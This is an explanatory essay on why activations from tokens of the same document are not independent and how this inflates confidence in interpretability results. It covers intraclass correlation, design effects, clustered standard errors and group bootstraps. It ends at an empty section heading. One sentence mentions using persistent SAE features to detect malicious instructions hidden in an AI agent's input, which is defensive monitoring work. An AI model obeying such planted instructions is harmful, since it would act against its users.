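# Non-independent tokens in interpretability datasets and the false confidence they produce

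## Tokens, documents and what counts as one observation

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network as it turns an input into an output. To study a language model, researchers run it on a collection of texts and record its internal state at thousands or millions of points. They then look for patterns in these records and may conclude, for example, that the model represents whether a text is a complaint, or that its internal state can be used to predict a wrong answer before the answer appears. Most statistical methods used for this assume that observations are independent, meaning that knowing one reveals nothing about another. Records from the same text are not independent, because they share a subject and an author and each depends on the words before it. A dataset of a hundred thousand records may therefore provide much less evidence than a hundred thousand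 independent observations would.

### How researchers build the dataset

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a 500-token letter to a ferry company begins, "The ferry was late, so Moira missed the vet." The software that splits text into tokens might divide this sentence into twelve. The comma and the full stop count as one each, and the name Moira counts as two, "Mo" and "ira", because it is rare.

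The model passes these tokens through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes an activation for each token position, which is a vector (a list of numbers, often several thousand long). A single run over the letter yields 500 activations per layer, so a researcher can get more data with almost no extra computation by keeping every position instead of one. Over many texts, the result is a table with one row per token. A careful researcher adds a column recording which text each row came from, so that rows from the same text can be identified later.

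Researchers then search the table for structure, hoping that structure in the activations corresponds to structure in the model's computation (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). They usually look for features. A feature is a direction or unit in activation space that researchers take to stand for one property of the text, such as the mention of a boat. The term has no satisfying formal definition, which Sharkey and colleagues count among the field's open problems.

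The most popular tools for finding features at the time of that review included the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small two-layer network. Its encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder holds a dictionary with one direction for each place in the list, and rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions whose numbers are not zero. The SAE is trained to rebuild activations accurately while using few directions at a time. On the token "ferry", for example, one direction for boats and another for public transport might be active. These dictionaries can be very large (one for GPT-4 had 16 million entries), but their contents depend on the training texts. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case where SAEs trained on general text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on text in chat format had one.

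A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the text from the activation. The researcher chooses the property in advance and labels the data for it. For the ferry letter the label might be "complaint", and all 500 rows would carry it. The researcher then tests the probe on rows held back from training and often reports an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

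### The sampled unit and the counted unit

The researcher in this example did not pick the token "vet" out of all the tokens in the world. The researcher picked a letter, and "vet" came with it, as did the other 499 tokens. The document is the sampled unit. The token is the counted unit, the one whose number appears in the paper as the size of the dataset. In other studies the sampled unit is a prompt, a question or a mathematics problem. A group is any such source that several observations share. (Statisticians often call it a cluster, but interpretability researchers also use that word for activations that lie close together.)

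How far a claim about text can generalize beyond the texts in the table depends on the unit that was sampled. Here that unit is the document, because a different draw would have replaced the whole ferry letter and changed all 500 of its rows at once. Taking more tokens from the letter gives a more exact picture of that letter, but doesn't show whether a complaint about a toaster produces similar activations. *How Random is a Corpus?* (Evert, 2006) makes a related point about word counts in linguistics: sentences are not random bags of words, and the randomness that the statistics need comes from the choice of the corpus.

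Suppose two datasets each contain 100,000 tokens. One has 500 tokens from each of 200 documents, and the other has ten tokens from each of 10,000 documents. If one document in a hundred is a complaint, each dataset will contain about 1,000 tokens from complaints on average. In the 200-document dataset, those tokens come from about two complaints. If both are about ferries, no analysis of their tokens can separate a feature for complaints from a feature for ferries. There is also a 13% chance (0.99 to the power of 200) that the dataset includes no complaints at all. In the 10,000-document dataset, the tokens come from about a hundred complaints on many subjects, so anything they have in common is much more likely to be related to complaining than to a particular subject.

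The gap between the two datasets depends on the quantity being measured. Some quantities vary as much within a document as between documents, and for those, another token from the same document is nearly as informative as one from a new document. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, using only ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. The heads behaved very consistently across the stories, so adding more stories would probably have changed the results little.

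The right unit also depends on what the claim is about. Trott ran nine separately initialized copies of each of four model sizes to test whether findings carry over from one model to another. For that question the sampled unit is the model, and adding sentences cannot make up for having too few models. In *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values in language models, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) cite a general rule from econometrics that the grouping depends on how researchers draw the sample and assign treatments, and that correlation within groups is not enough on its own to determine it.

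### The same error in other sciences

Researchers in several fields have mistaken the units they counted for the units they sampled. In psychology, the best-known warning is Herbert H. Clark's 1973 paper, *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. Experimenters at the time treated their participants as a sample from a larger population, but they analyzed the words and sentences they used as if no others existed, which statisticians call treating them as a fixed effect. Clark argued that linguistic materials vary in idiosyncratic ways, as people do, and that an analysis has to allfor both kinds of variation. In *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items*, Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) trace the concern back to work by Coleman in 1964. They explain that the materials must be a sample because there are too many possible words and sentences for any experiment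 to include them all.

*More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (Forster and Dickinson, 1976) reported simulations of tests that allowed for variation among participants only, or among items only. In extreme cases, such a test could exceed its intended false positive rate by a factor of at least ten, so a test with an intended rate of 5% would produce false positives at least half the time. Clark's paper helped move the field toward a new convention that a result had to be significant in both an analysis by participants and an analysis by items.

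*Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) explains the principle with an invented trial of cat food. Over 28 days, an expert serves one recipe in the morning and another in the evening, varying the order, and weighs what the cat eats. The results favor one recipe, and a standard test that treats the 56 meals as independent gives a p-value of 0.09, which is weak but suggestive. But only seven cats took part, and each has its own appetite and tastes, so meals eaten by the same cat are not independent. Barr and colleagues add that because each cat ate both recipes, an analyst can subtract its general appetite and compare the recipes more precisely. Having many rows per group does no harm if the analysis accounts for which group each row belongs to.

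Ecologists call this problem pseudoreplication, a term Hurlbert introduced in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (1984). In one of Hurlbert's examples, a researcher tests whether maple leaves rot at different speeds at depths of one meter and ten meters in a lake by sinking eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth. A significant difference between the two sets of bags is good evidence that the two spots differ, but it is no evidence about the effect of depth, because two spots at the same depth might differ just as much. Hurlbert examined 176 experimental studies published since 1960 and found pseudoreplication in 27% of them, or 48% of those that used inferential statistics.

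Hurlbert sees the error as pairing a sampling plan with a test that does not suit the claim. Eight bags at one spot are fine for a claim about that spot, and likewise 500 tokens from one letter are fine for a claim about that letter. Hurlbert also separates errors that a researcher can fix by reanalyzing the data from errors that require a new experiment. An analyst can correct a wrong standard error if the table records which document each token came from, but must collect more data if the dataset has too few documents.

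The closest parallel to interpretability is single-cell biology, where researchers measure gene activity in thousands of cells from a handful of donors. They sample specimens first and then cells from each specimen, but naive tests use the number of cells as the sample size (*Single-cell differential expression analysis between conditions within nested settings*, 2025). *A practical solution to pseudoreplication bias in single-cell studies* (Zimmerman, Espeland and Langefeld, 2021) measured the resulting error on simulated data in which the two groups of donors did not differ. With five donors per group and 50 cells from each donor, a widely used test that ignored the donors gave false positives 56% of the time instead of the intended 5%. With 500 cells per donor, the rate rose to 86%. When the same test accounted for which donor each cell came from, the rate stayed between 6% and 7%.

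Squair, Gautier and colleagues (2021), in *Confronting false discoveries in single-cell differential expression*, compared fourteen methods on eighteen real datasets that had a reference answer from a separate measurement of the same cell populations. The six best methods all merged the cells of each animal or donor before testing. When the researchers shuffled the labels that tied cells to their sources and merged the cells again, these methods lost their advantage, so the benefit had come from knowing each cell's source rather than from averaging. In simulations with no real difference, methods that compared individual cells falsely identified hundreds of genes as differing, and adding cells increased the number of false findings.

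In simulations by Squair and colleagues, adding donors reduced the number of false discoveries. Zimmerman and colleagues, who held the number of cells per donor constant, saw no such improvement. With 50 cells per donor, the naive test was wrong 56% of the time with either five or 40 donors per group. More donors add real evidence, but they do not by themselves correct a test that ignores which cells came from the same donor. *From telomere dysfunction to seno-antigen selection* (2026), a review of immune therapies against senescent cells, still lists pseudoreplication as the primary concern in single-cell analysis.

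### What is different about activations

Cells from one donor resemble each other because they share genes and surroundings, but one cell is not an input to the next. Activations are more closely linked, because in a typical language model the activation at each position is a function of the token there and all the tokens before it. The activation at "vet" can therefore carry information from "ferry" and "late". The activations at positions 400 and 401 of the letter share 400 input tokens, and the second has only one more.

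Attention heads move much of this information between tokens. Trott studied heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, measuring the share of each head's attention that went one token back, averaged over a sentence from its second token onward. In models of 14 to 410 million parameters, such heads emerged after roughly 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, so passing information from one position to the next is among the first things these models learn to do.

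Keeping only widely spaced positions, say the 10th and the 490th, does not make the rows independent. Both activations still have the opening words of the letter among their inputs, and both still come from a complaint about a ferry. Running the same model on the same text again does not help either, because it returns the same activations apart from small numerical differences, whereas a second cell from the same donor is at least a new measurement. Shared inputs do not make two activations identical, since the current token also matters a great deal, so their similarity has to be measured.

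Treating such rows as independent causes two separate problems, and the first is overstated precision. The usual formula for a standard error divides by the square root of the number of observations, so an analyst who enters 100,000 tokens instead of 200 documents can get error bars that are far too narrow, even though the average itself may be sound. Statisticians express the size of this error through the design effect.

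The other harm is leakage between training and test data. If a researcher splits the rows at random, the ferry letter will have tokens on both sides. A probe can then do well on the test rows by recognizing the letter, without having learned anything that applies to other complaints. The score itself is then wrong, and wider error bars would not correct it because they would still surround the score for familiar documents. Keeping each document on one side of the split would not correct the error bars, because the test rows would still come in groups.

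## Why activations from one document resemble each other

Activations from one document resemble each other partly because parts of the text resemble each other, and the model's processing adds to this resemblance. The strength of the resemblance varies across features and layers.

### Resemblance in the text

Words recur in bursts. Suppose "ferry" makes up one in every 10,000 tokens of a large collection. If tokens were independent, a 500-token letter would contain the word 0.05 times on average, and a letter that had already used it would be no more likely than any other to use it again. But a letter that mentions a ferry once will probably do so again, while most letters never mention one. *Poisson Mixtures* (Church and Gale, 1995) showed that a word's count varies more between documents than independence would allow, and attributed the extra variation to hidden differences such as topic,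 author and genre. *Distribution of Content Words and Phrases in Text and Language Modelling* (Katz, 1996) separately modeled whether a document uses a word and how often it repeats the word.

A document also has properties that stay the same throughout, whichever words it uses. The ferry letter, for example, has one author, one language and the layout of a letter. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much such properties matter. They cut documents into chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and ran each chunk through the model Qwen3.5-9B-Base separately, so attention could not carry information between chunks. For each chunk, they ranked 749 candidate chunks by how similar their SAE features were to its own. Only one candidate came from the same document, and it shared few words with the original chunk. An SAE trained to predict neighboring chunks placed the right candidate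 in the top five 77% of the time, compared with 64% for the best SAE trained on single tokens and 0.7% for guessing.

### Resemblance that the model adds

In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) observed that shared context makes activations alike even in a small, untrained five-layer language model. Before training, attention spreads almost evenly over the context, so each layer adds roughly the average of all the tokens so far. The averages at two positions include some of the same tokens, so the activations there are similar. The correlation between positions was 0.013 in the first layer and 0.066 in the fourth, however far apart the positions were. There was no such correlation at the initial step, which only looks up each token's vector.

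Training removed most of this uniform resemblance and replaced it with resemblance that depended on the content. Cagnetta and Acevedo trained the model on an artificial language in which hidden symbols generate the tokens, and higher-level symbols govern longer runs of tokens. Near the end of a sentence, the correlation between positions in the fourth layer was 13 times lower at a distance of eight tokens than at seven. Positions seven tokens apart both encoded the same hidden symbol, but one token earlier, the model had not yet processed enough of the sentence to identify that symbol. Positions therefore resembled each other for as long as the model represented a property they shared.

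### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how strongly observations from the same group resemble each other. It is the share of a quantity's total variance that lies between groups:

ρ = between-group variance / (between-group variance + within-group variance)

If the groups are documents, ρ is the correlation between the values of two tokens drawn at random from the same document. It is 0 when all documents have the same underlying average, and 1 when all tokens within each document have the same value.

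The usual way to estimate ρ is a one-way analysis of variance. For k documents with m tokens each, the analyst computes two mean squares:

MSB = m × (sum of squared differences between each document's mean and the overall mean) / (k − 1)

MSW = (sum of squared differences between each token and its document's mean) / (k(m − 1))

The estimate is then:

ρ = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (m − 1) × MSW)

The formula subtracts MSW because document means computed from only a few tokens each would differ by chance even if the documents were alike. If the documents have different lengths, the analyst replaces m with (N − S/N)/(k − 1), where N is the total number of tokens and S is the sum of the squared document lengths.

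The table below gives invented activations for two features on four tokens from each of three letters. One feature responds to boats, and the other has the value 6 on a comma and 0 elsewhere.

| Letter | Boat feature | Comma feature |
|---|---|---|
| Late ferry | 7, 10, 7, 8 | 0, 6, 0, 6 |
| Leaking rowing boat | 6, 5, 8, 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Broken toaster | 0, 0, 3, 1 | 0, 0, 6, 0 |

For the boat feature, the letters have means of 8, 6 and 1, and the overall mean is 5. MSB is 4 × (9 + 1 + 16) / 2 = 52. The squared differences from each letter's own mean add up to 18, so MSW is 18 / 9 = 2. The estimate of ρ is (52 − 2) / (52 + 3 × 2), or 0.86. For the comma feature, the letters have means of 3, 0 and 1.5, MSB is 9 and MSW is 7. The estimate is (9 − 7) / (9 + 3 × 7), or 0.07.

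Both estimates come from the same twelve tokens, so a dataset has no single ρ. An analyst has to estimate ρ separately for each quantity, using far more than three documents. Estimates from so few are very rough, and can even be negative if the document means happen to lie closer together than chance would predict. Even a small ρ can matter, because its effect on error bars grows with the number of tokens per document.

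### Distance and depth

Autocorrelation is the correlation between values at two positions a given distance apart. It shows whether the resemblance fades with distance, whereas ρ averages over all pairs of tokens in a document. To apply it to activations, which are vectors, Cagnetta and Acevedo subtracted the average activation at each position from the two activations being compared. They then took the dot product of the results, scaled so that identical activations would score 1.

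Cagnetta and Acevedo measured the autocorrelation of activations in five open models with between 160 million and 9 billion parameters, using 500 text samples from the Pile, a large public collection. In the shallowest layers, autocorrelation disappeared within a few tokens. In the deepest layers, it fell at first and then reached a plateau that lasted across the whole context. At any given distance between tokens, it was generally higher in deeper layers, although the curves for the smallest model crossed in places. Cagnetta and Acevedo think autocorrelation grows with depth because deeper layers represent more abstract properties, which stay the same for longer stretches of text. To test this, they removed single long-lasting SAE features from the activations of the deepest available layer, which lowered the autocorrelation by 3% to 13%. Removing a feature that was active but did not last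 changed it by less than 1%.

The plateau comes from an offset shared by all the tokens in a text. When Cagnetta and Acevedo shuffled the positions within each text, the autocorrelation no longer depended on distance but stayed at a constant level, which was higher in deeper layers. When they subtracted each text's average activation, the plateau disappeared. The autocorrelation averaged over all pairs of positions in a text is, in effect, ρ for the activation as a whole. Researchers should therefore expect more dependence in late layers than in early ones, even between widely spaced tokens.

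*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found that the autocorrelation also depends on where in the text the two tokens are, so a single curve averages over different patterns. The study used Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on text from the Pile and compared tokens 5 to 20 positions apart. It also found that, with 500 tokens of context, a weighted sum of earlier activations could account for up to 80% of the variance in the current one.

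That result does not mean that ρ is 0.8, because the method fits a new set of 500 weights to every activation, which makes a good fit much easier. Activations in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 dimensions, so 500 unrelated vectors would account for about 22% of the variance if the variance were spread evenly over all directions. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so the share due to chance is probably higher.

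### Persistence of single features

Grammar links tokens in the same sentence, which could make activations persist even without the wider document. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) separated the effect of grammar from that of the wider document by comparing real documents from the Pile with a shuffled control that joined sentences from different documents. The control keeps the word order within each sentence but has no continuous topic across sentences.

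Researchers trained standard SAEs on activations from Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Each time a feature became active, they measured how much of the increase in that feature's direction, relative to its usual level, remained in later activations. In both models, the increase faded more slowly in real documents than in the control. Earlier feature values also helped reconstruct later activations, but only when they came from the same document. Persistence therefore depends partly on the document and not just on the sentence.

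Luo and colleagues also found that long-lasting features became active more often than expected at punctuation and conjunctions, while short-lived ones did so at nouns. This complicates the comma example. A feature that responds only to commas should have a low ρ, but a feature that is active at commas may also carry information about the subject of the text. An analyst cannot tell these two kinds of feature apart from the label "comma" and has to estimate ρ from the data.

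Most features are active only in short runs. In Gemma 2 2B, Cagnetta and Acevedo found that the average unbroken run of the 1,000 most active features in each layer grew from 1.1 tokens in the first layer to 1.8 in deeper ones. When they shuffled the positions within each text, the average stayed between 1.1 and 1.3. A feature can have short runs and still have a high ρ. For example, a feature that switches on and off throughout the ferry letter and never appears in the toaster letter has short runs, but its average activation differs greatly between the two letters.

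Wang and colleagues measured persistence over longer stretches using what they call persistence lift. This is the probability that a feature is active in two adjacent chunks of one document, minus the same probability for chunks of matching length from different documents. Their test used 2,048 pairs of chunks and a sample of 8,192 features per SAE. The SAE trained to predict neighboring chunks had the highest average lift. As in their retrieval test, the model read the chunks separately, so the lift reflects similarities in the text and excludes any effect of attention between them.

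Dividing a feature's lift by its largest possible value gives ρ for whether the feature is active. Suppose a feature is active in 10% of chunks. Two chunks from different documents will both activate it 1% of the time. If two chunks from the same document both activate it 6% of the time, the lift is 5 percentage points. The largest possible lift is 9 points, which the feature would reach if it were always active in both chunks or neither, so ρ is 5/9, or 0.56. A feature active in only 1% of chunks cannot have a lift above 0.99 points, however persistent it is, so lift averaged across features mostly reflects the more common ones.

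### Dependence as a signal

Several researchers want to model this dependence because it contains information about what a text means. Lubana and colleagues argue that standard SAEs are poorly suited to language because they assume independence over time. The training objective adds up the reconstruction error and a penalty for active features token by token. In Bayesian terms, the penalty corresponds to a prior, an assumption made before seeing the data about which features are likely to be active. Because the penalty is a sum over tokens, the prior is a product over tokens, which means that it treats them as independent. The prior also implies that the typical number of active features stays constant along the text, but Lubana and colleagues found that activations varied in more directions at later positions.

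Under a prior of this kind, training does nothing to favor continuity, but the features can still be dependent. Luo and colleagues found persistence in standard SAEs that had no term encouraging it. On short stories, Lubana and colleagues found that the features of standard SAEs matched the fast-changing component of the activations (similarity 0.54) better than the slow-changing component (about 0.36). Their alternative splits each activation into a part that earlier tokens predict and a part that is new. The predictable part had a similarity of 0.75 to the slow-changing component.

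In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that meaning stays stable across neighboring tokens while grammar changes quickly. They reserved 20% of an SAE's features for lasting properties and added a term to the training objective that made these features similar on adjacent tokens and different across unrelated texts. On Gemma-2-2B, the largest jumps in these features between adjacent tokens averaged 0.10, relative to the change in the activation, compared with 0.15 for the corresponding features of an SAE trained without the extra term. Both SAEs explained 75% of the variance, so the added smoothness reduced accuracy little, if at all.

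Luo and colleagues trained a persistent SAE in which how long each feature lasts is learned. A feature's value is a weighted average of its previous value and its response to the current token, and the SAE learns the weight on the previous value, up to a maximum of 0.999. With a weight of 0.5, half of the old value is gone after one token. With the maximum weight, losing half takes about 690 tokens. Most features ended up with short timescales, but the slowest 1% could still be used to detect a malicious instruction hidden in an AI agent's input hundreds of tokens after it appeared, when detection using faster features had fallen toward chance.

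Bhalla and colleagues plotted the last 20 tokens of each question in a set of exam questions, and the lasting features placed tokens from the same question close together. The SAE had succeeded in finding, without labels, what the tokens of a question have in common. The result also shows that, for these features, 20 tokens from one question provide little more evidence about questions in general than one token would. Features trained to persist will tend to have a high ρ, so correcting for dependence matters more in studies that use them.

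Removing the dependence from the data is not always a solution either. Subtracting each text's average activation eliminates the plateau, but Cagnetta and Acevedo point out that this average may encode information that matters throughout the text. In the ferry letter, the average could encode the fact that the letter is a complaint. A researcher studying complaints has to keep that information and account for the dependence when calculating the standard error.

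## Standard errors when tokens come in documents

A standard error describes how much an estimate would vary if researchers repeated the study with a new sample. The usual formula treats tokens as independent, so it gives too small a value when tokens are sampled as whole documents. Researchers can correct this with a formula that accounts for grouping by document or by resampling documents rather than tokens, but both methods become unreliable when there are few documents.

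### The design effect

Suppose a researcher estimates the average activation of a boat feature in a large collection of letters by recording the feature on m tokens in each of k letters. Its activation has variance σ² across all tokens in the collection. Activations in different letters are independent, but any two in the same letter have correlation ρ, the intraclass correlation, and therefore covariance ρσ².

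The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances of its terms. Here there are km variances of σ². Each token also shares its letter with m − 1 others, which gives km(m − 1) covariances of ρσ² (each pair counts twice, once in each order). The variance of the sum is therefore:

kmσ² + km(m − 1)ρσ²

The mean is the sum divided by km, so its variance is the expression above divided by (km)²:

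Var(mean) = (σ² / km) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If all the tokens were independent, the variance would be σ²/km. The factor in brackets is the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) traces it to Kish's 1965 work on surveys, and economists know a closely related quantity as the Moulton factor. If the correlation varies between pairs of tokens, for example because it fades with distance, using the average over all pairs gives the same variance. If the letters differ in length, their average length is a reasonable substitute for m, though it understates the design effect when a few letters are much longer than the rest.

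A 500-token letter contributes 500 variances and 249,500 covariances to the sum. Because there are so many covariances, ignoring the groups can cause large errors even when every correlation within them is very small, as *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) points out.

Dividing the number of tokens by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent tokens that would give the same precision:

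effective sample size = km / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If ρ is 0.05 in the dataset of 200 documents with 500 tokens each, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.05 = 25.95, so the 100,000 tokens give about the same precision as 3,850 independent ones. The true standard error is √25.95, or about 5.1, times the naive one, which treats tokens as independent. If there were no effect, a test using the naive standard error would give a false positive about 70% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

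Collecting more tokens from the same documents would hardly help. The variance of the mean can also be written as the sum of two parts:

Var(mean) = ρσ²/k + (1 − ρ)σ²/(km)

The term ρσ²/k comes from differences between documents and does not depend on m. The effective sample size therefore cannot exceed k/ρ, which is 4,000 in this example, however many tokens the researcher takes from each document. Doubling the tokens per document to 1,000 would raise it from about 3,850 to about 3,930, while doubling the number of documents instead would raise it to about 7,700.

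With 10,000 documents of ten tokens each, the total is still 100,000 tokens, but the design effect is only 1.45 and the effective sample size is about 69,000. The table compares the two datasets for other values of ρ.

| ρ | Effective sample size, 200 documents × 500 tokens | Effective sample size, 10,000 documents × 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 66,700 | 99,100 |
| 0.01 | 16,700 | 91,700 |
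| 0.05 | 3,850 | 69,000 |
| 0.2 | 990 | 35,700 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 18,200 |

A probe's accuracy is the average of its per-token scores, where each score is 1 if the probe was right and 0 if it was wrong. The design effect for this accuracy depends on whether the probe's mistakes are concentrated in particular documents, which the ρ of the activations does not measure.

### The clustered standard error

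The design effect is most useful for planning a study. Once the data exist, an analyst can calculate a corrected standard error directly, without estimating ρ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a method from the social sciences, the clustered standard error, for evaluations that score a language model on a set of questions. In many of these evaluations, several questions refer to the same passage of text and therefore form a group. Miller's formula, with g for the group, is:

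SE_clustered = √[ SE_naive² + (1/n²) × Σ_g Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) (s_ig − s̄)(s_jg − s̄) ]

- n is the total number of observations.
- s_ig is the value of observation i in group g. In Miller's case it is the score on a question, but it could equally be a feature's activation on a token.
- s̄ is the mean of all the observations.
- SE_naive is the usual standard error, which treats the observations as independent.
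- The triple sum goes through every group and every pair of different observations within it, and multiplies their deviations from the mean.

If two observations in a group are both above the mean or both below it, the product of their deviations from the mean is positive and increases the standard error. If observations in a group are unrelated, these products tend to cancel out, and the standard error is close to the naive one. If all observations within each group are identical, each group counts as a single observation.

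The formula has a shorter equivalent that avoids going through the pairs. The analyst adds up the deviations in each group, squares each group's total, adds the squares, divides by n² and takes the square root. (The result is very slightly lower, because the naive formula divides by n − 1 where this one divides by n.)

In the previous section's invented example, each of the three letters had four tokens, and the boat feature had an overall mean of 5. The deviations from that mean add up to 12 in the ferry letter, 4 in the rowing boat letter and −16 in the toaster letter. The squares of these totals add up to 416. Dividing 416 by 12², where 12 is the number of tokens, and taking the square root gives a clustered standard error of 1.70, compared with a naive one of 0.96.

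Miller compared the two standard errors on three evaluations, using results from Anthropic's models. DROP and RACE-H contain several questions about each passage, and MGSM contains school mathematics problems, each translated into several languages. The last column of the table gives the approximate ρ implied by the ratio.

| Evaluation | Questions | Groups | Naive standard error (points) | Clustered standard error (points) | Ratio | Implied ρ |
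|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 0.09 |

On DROP, the clustered standard error was more than three times the naive one, so the 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. The correction was small on RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage and a low ρ. Activation datasets often have hundreds of tokens per document, so the correction can be much larger than on DROP even at a far lower ρ.

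To compare two models on the same questions, Miller subtracts one model's score from the other's on each question and calculates the clustered standard error of the differences. The same method works for two probes tested on the same documents, where it removes the variation that comes from some documents being difficult for both probes. *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), Anthropic's summary of Miller's paper, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between the scores of leading models on popular evaluations. If the two models' scores vary equally, a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance of the difference. Because pairing narrows error bars while clustering widens them, a comparison that uses both won't necessarily have wider error bars than one that uses neither.

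### Resampling whole documents

Some statistics, such as the AUROC of a probe, have no simple formula for the clustered standard error. The group bootstrap works for most of them. It imitates the drawing of new samples by drawing repeatedly from the documents in the dataset:

1. Draw k documents at random from the k in the dataset, with replacement. Some documents will come up several times and others not at all.
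2. Keep all the tokens of each document drawn, and include them again each time the document comes up.
3. Calculate the statistic on this new dataset.
4. Repeat the first three steps several thousand times.
5. Sort the results. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of a 95% confidence interval.

An ordinary bootstrap resamples single tokens, so it would repeat the naive error of treating tokens from the same document as if they came from different documents.

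The group bootstrap can fail when a label is rare. Suppose only two of the 200 documents are complaints. About 13% of the resampled datasets will contain neither of them, so the AUROC of a complaint probe will be undefined. In the others, the score will depend on just those two documents. The analyst could discard the resamples without complaints, but the interval would still be a poor guide to how the probe performs on complaints in general.

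A variant called the hierarchical bootstrap also resamples the tokens within each document drawn. Anglin compared it with the group bootstrap in simulations of a text classifier whose accuracy averaged 90% but varied between writers (ρ was about 0.1). With 20 writers and about 30 texts each, 95% confidence intervals contained the true accuracy 91.7% of the time with the group bootstrap and 94.7% with the hierarchical one. Both methods included an adjustment for scores close to 100%. With only about three texts per writer, the hierarchical intervals were too wide.

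The hierarchical bootstrap gives wider intervals because it counts the variation within groups twice. The averages of the resampled groups already contain that variation, and resampling the texts adds it again. With 30 texts per writer, the extra width happened to offset the group bootstrap's overly narrow intervals. With 500 tokens per document and a ρ of 0.05, the double counting would add only about 4% to the variance, so it would do little to correct intervals based on too few documents.

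A mixed model is an alternative to the clustered standard error and the bootstrap. It is a regression with a random effect for each document, which represents how far the document's average lies above or below the overall average. It is preferable in three situations. If the data have two overlapping kinds of group, such as documents and words that recur across documents, the model can include random effects for both, as psychologists do for participants and items. If documents differ greatly in length, the model can weight them more efficiently than a simple average over tokens does. If the researcher wants to know ρ itself, the model estimates the variance between and within documents, from which ρ can be calculated.

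A mixed model needs stronger assumptions than clustered standard errors do. A model with one random effect per document assumes that any two tokens in a document are equally correlated, however far apart they are, but activations are often more similar between nearby tokens. Clustered standard errors allow any pattern of correlation within a group and assume only that the groups are independent of each other, which is why MacKinnon and colleagues prefer them.

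### Too few documents

A clustered standard error is itself an estimate, and its accuracy depends mainly on the number of groups. With few groups, it is usually too small. In the example of the three letters, this happens because the formula measures how far each letter lies from the sample mean, which was calculated from those same letters and so lies closer to them than the true mean does. Multiplying the variance by k/(k − 1), where k is the number of groups, corrects for this and raises the standard error from 1.70 to 2.08.

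The confidence interval also has to allow for uncertainty in the standard error. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the mean when there are many groups, but with three groups it should extend 4.30, the value from a t distribution with two degrees of freedom. The interval for the boat feature then runs from about −4 to 14, while the naive interval runs from 3.1 to 6.9. The clustered standard error is so imprecise with three letters that, for the comma feature in the same data, its uncorrected value (0.71) is lower than the naive standard error (0.78).

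Didenko and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from the economists Cameron and Miller that clustered standard errors need about 50 groups. They add that with 11 to 20 groups, a test with an intended false positive rate of 5% produces false positives 8% to 12% of the time. Only groups that inform the estimate count toward the 50. A dataset of 200 documents has enough groups for the average activation over all text, but if only two of the documents are complaints, an estimate of how complaints differ from other letters has only two groups on one side of the comparison.

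For regressions with few groups, MacKinnon and colleagues recommend the wild bootstrap. Suppose a researcher tests whether a feature is more active in complaints than in other letters. The researcher first fits a model that assumes no difference and calculates the residuals, the gaps between the actual values and the model's predictions. For each new dataset, the researcher randomly keeps or flips the signs of the residuals, making the same choice for all the tokens in a letter, and then adds the residuals back to the predictions. Each new dataset has the same correlation within letters as the real one but no systematic difference between complaints and other letters. The p-value is the share of these datasets in which the test statistic is at least as large as in the real data.

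The wild bootstrap only works for regressions, so it cannot provide an interval for an AUROC. It also cannot make up for a very small number of groups. With five documents, there are only 32 ways to assign the signs. In a test of a simple mean, the real data and the version with every sign flipped always count among the extreme results, so the p-value cannot fall below 2/32, or about 0.06, however strong the effect.

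Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that standard error bars are appropriate for benchmarks with thousands of examples but are usually far too small for those with fewer than a few hundred. These error bars rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which states that the average of many independent observations approximately follows a normal distribution. Miller's recommendations also rely on the theorem and assume a large number of questions. A dataset with 100,000 token rows may still be too small a sample, because the theorem requires many independent documents.

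The problem is worst for scores close to 100%. In Anglin's example, a classifier finds 88% of 30 positive cases. The standard interval runs from 76.3% to 99.6%, while the Wilson interval, which works better in small samples, runs from 71.9% to 95.5%. An analyst can adapt the Wilson interval to grouped data by replacing the number of observations with the effective sample size, then reducing that further to allow for the small number of groups. In Anglin's simulations with 20 writers and about 30 texts each, a similar interval contained the true value 93.0% of the time with the effective sample size alone and 94.7% with both adjustments.

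### What grouping changed in two studies

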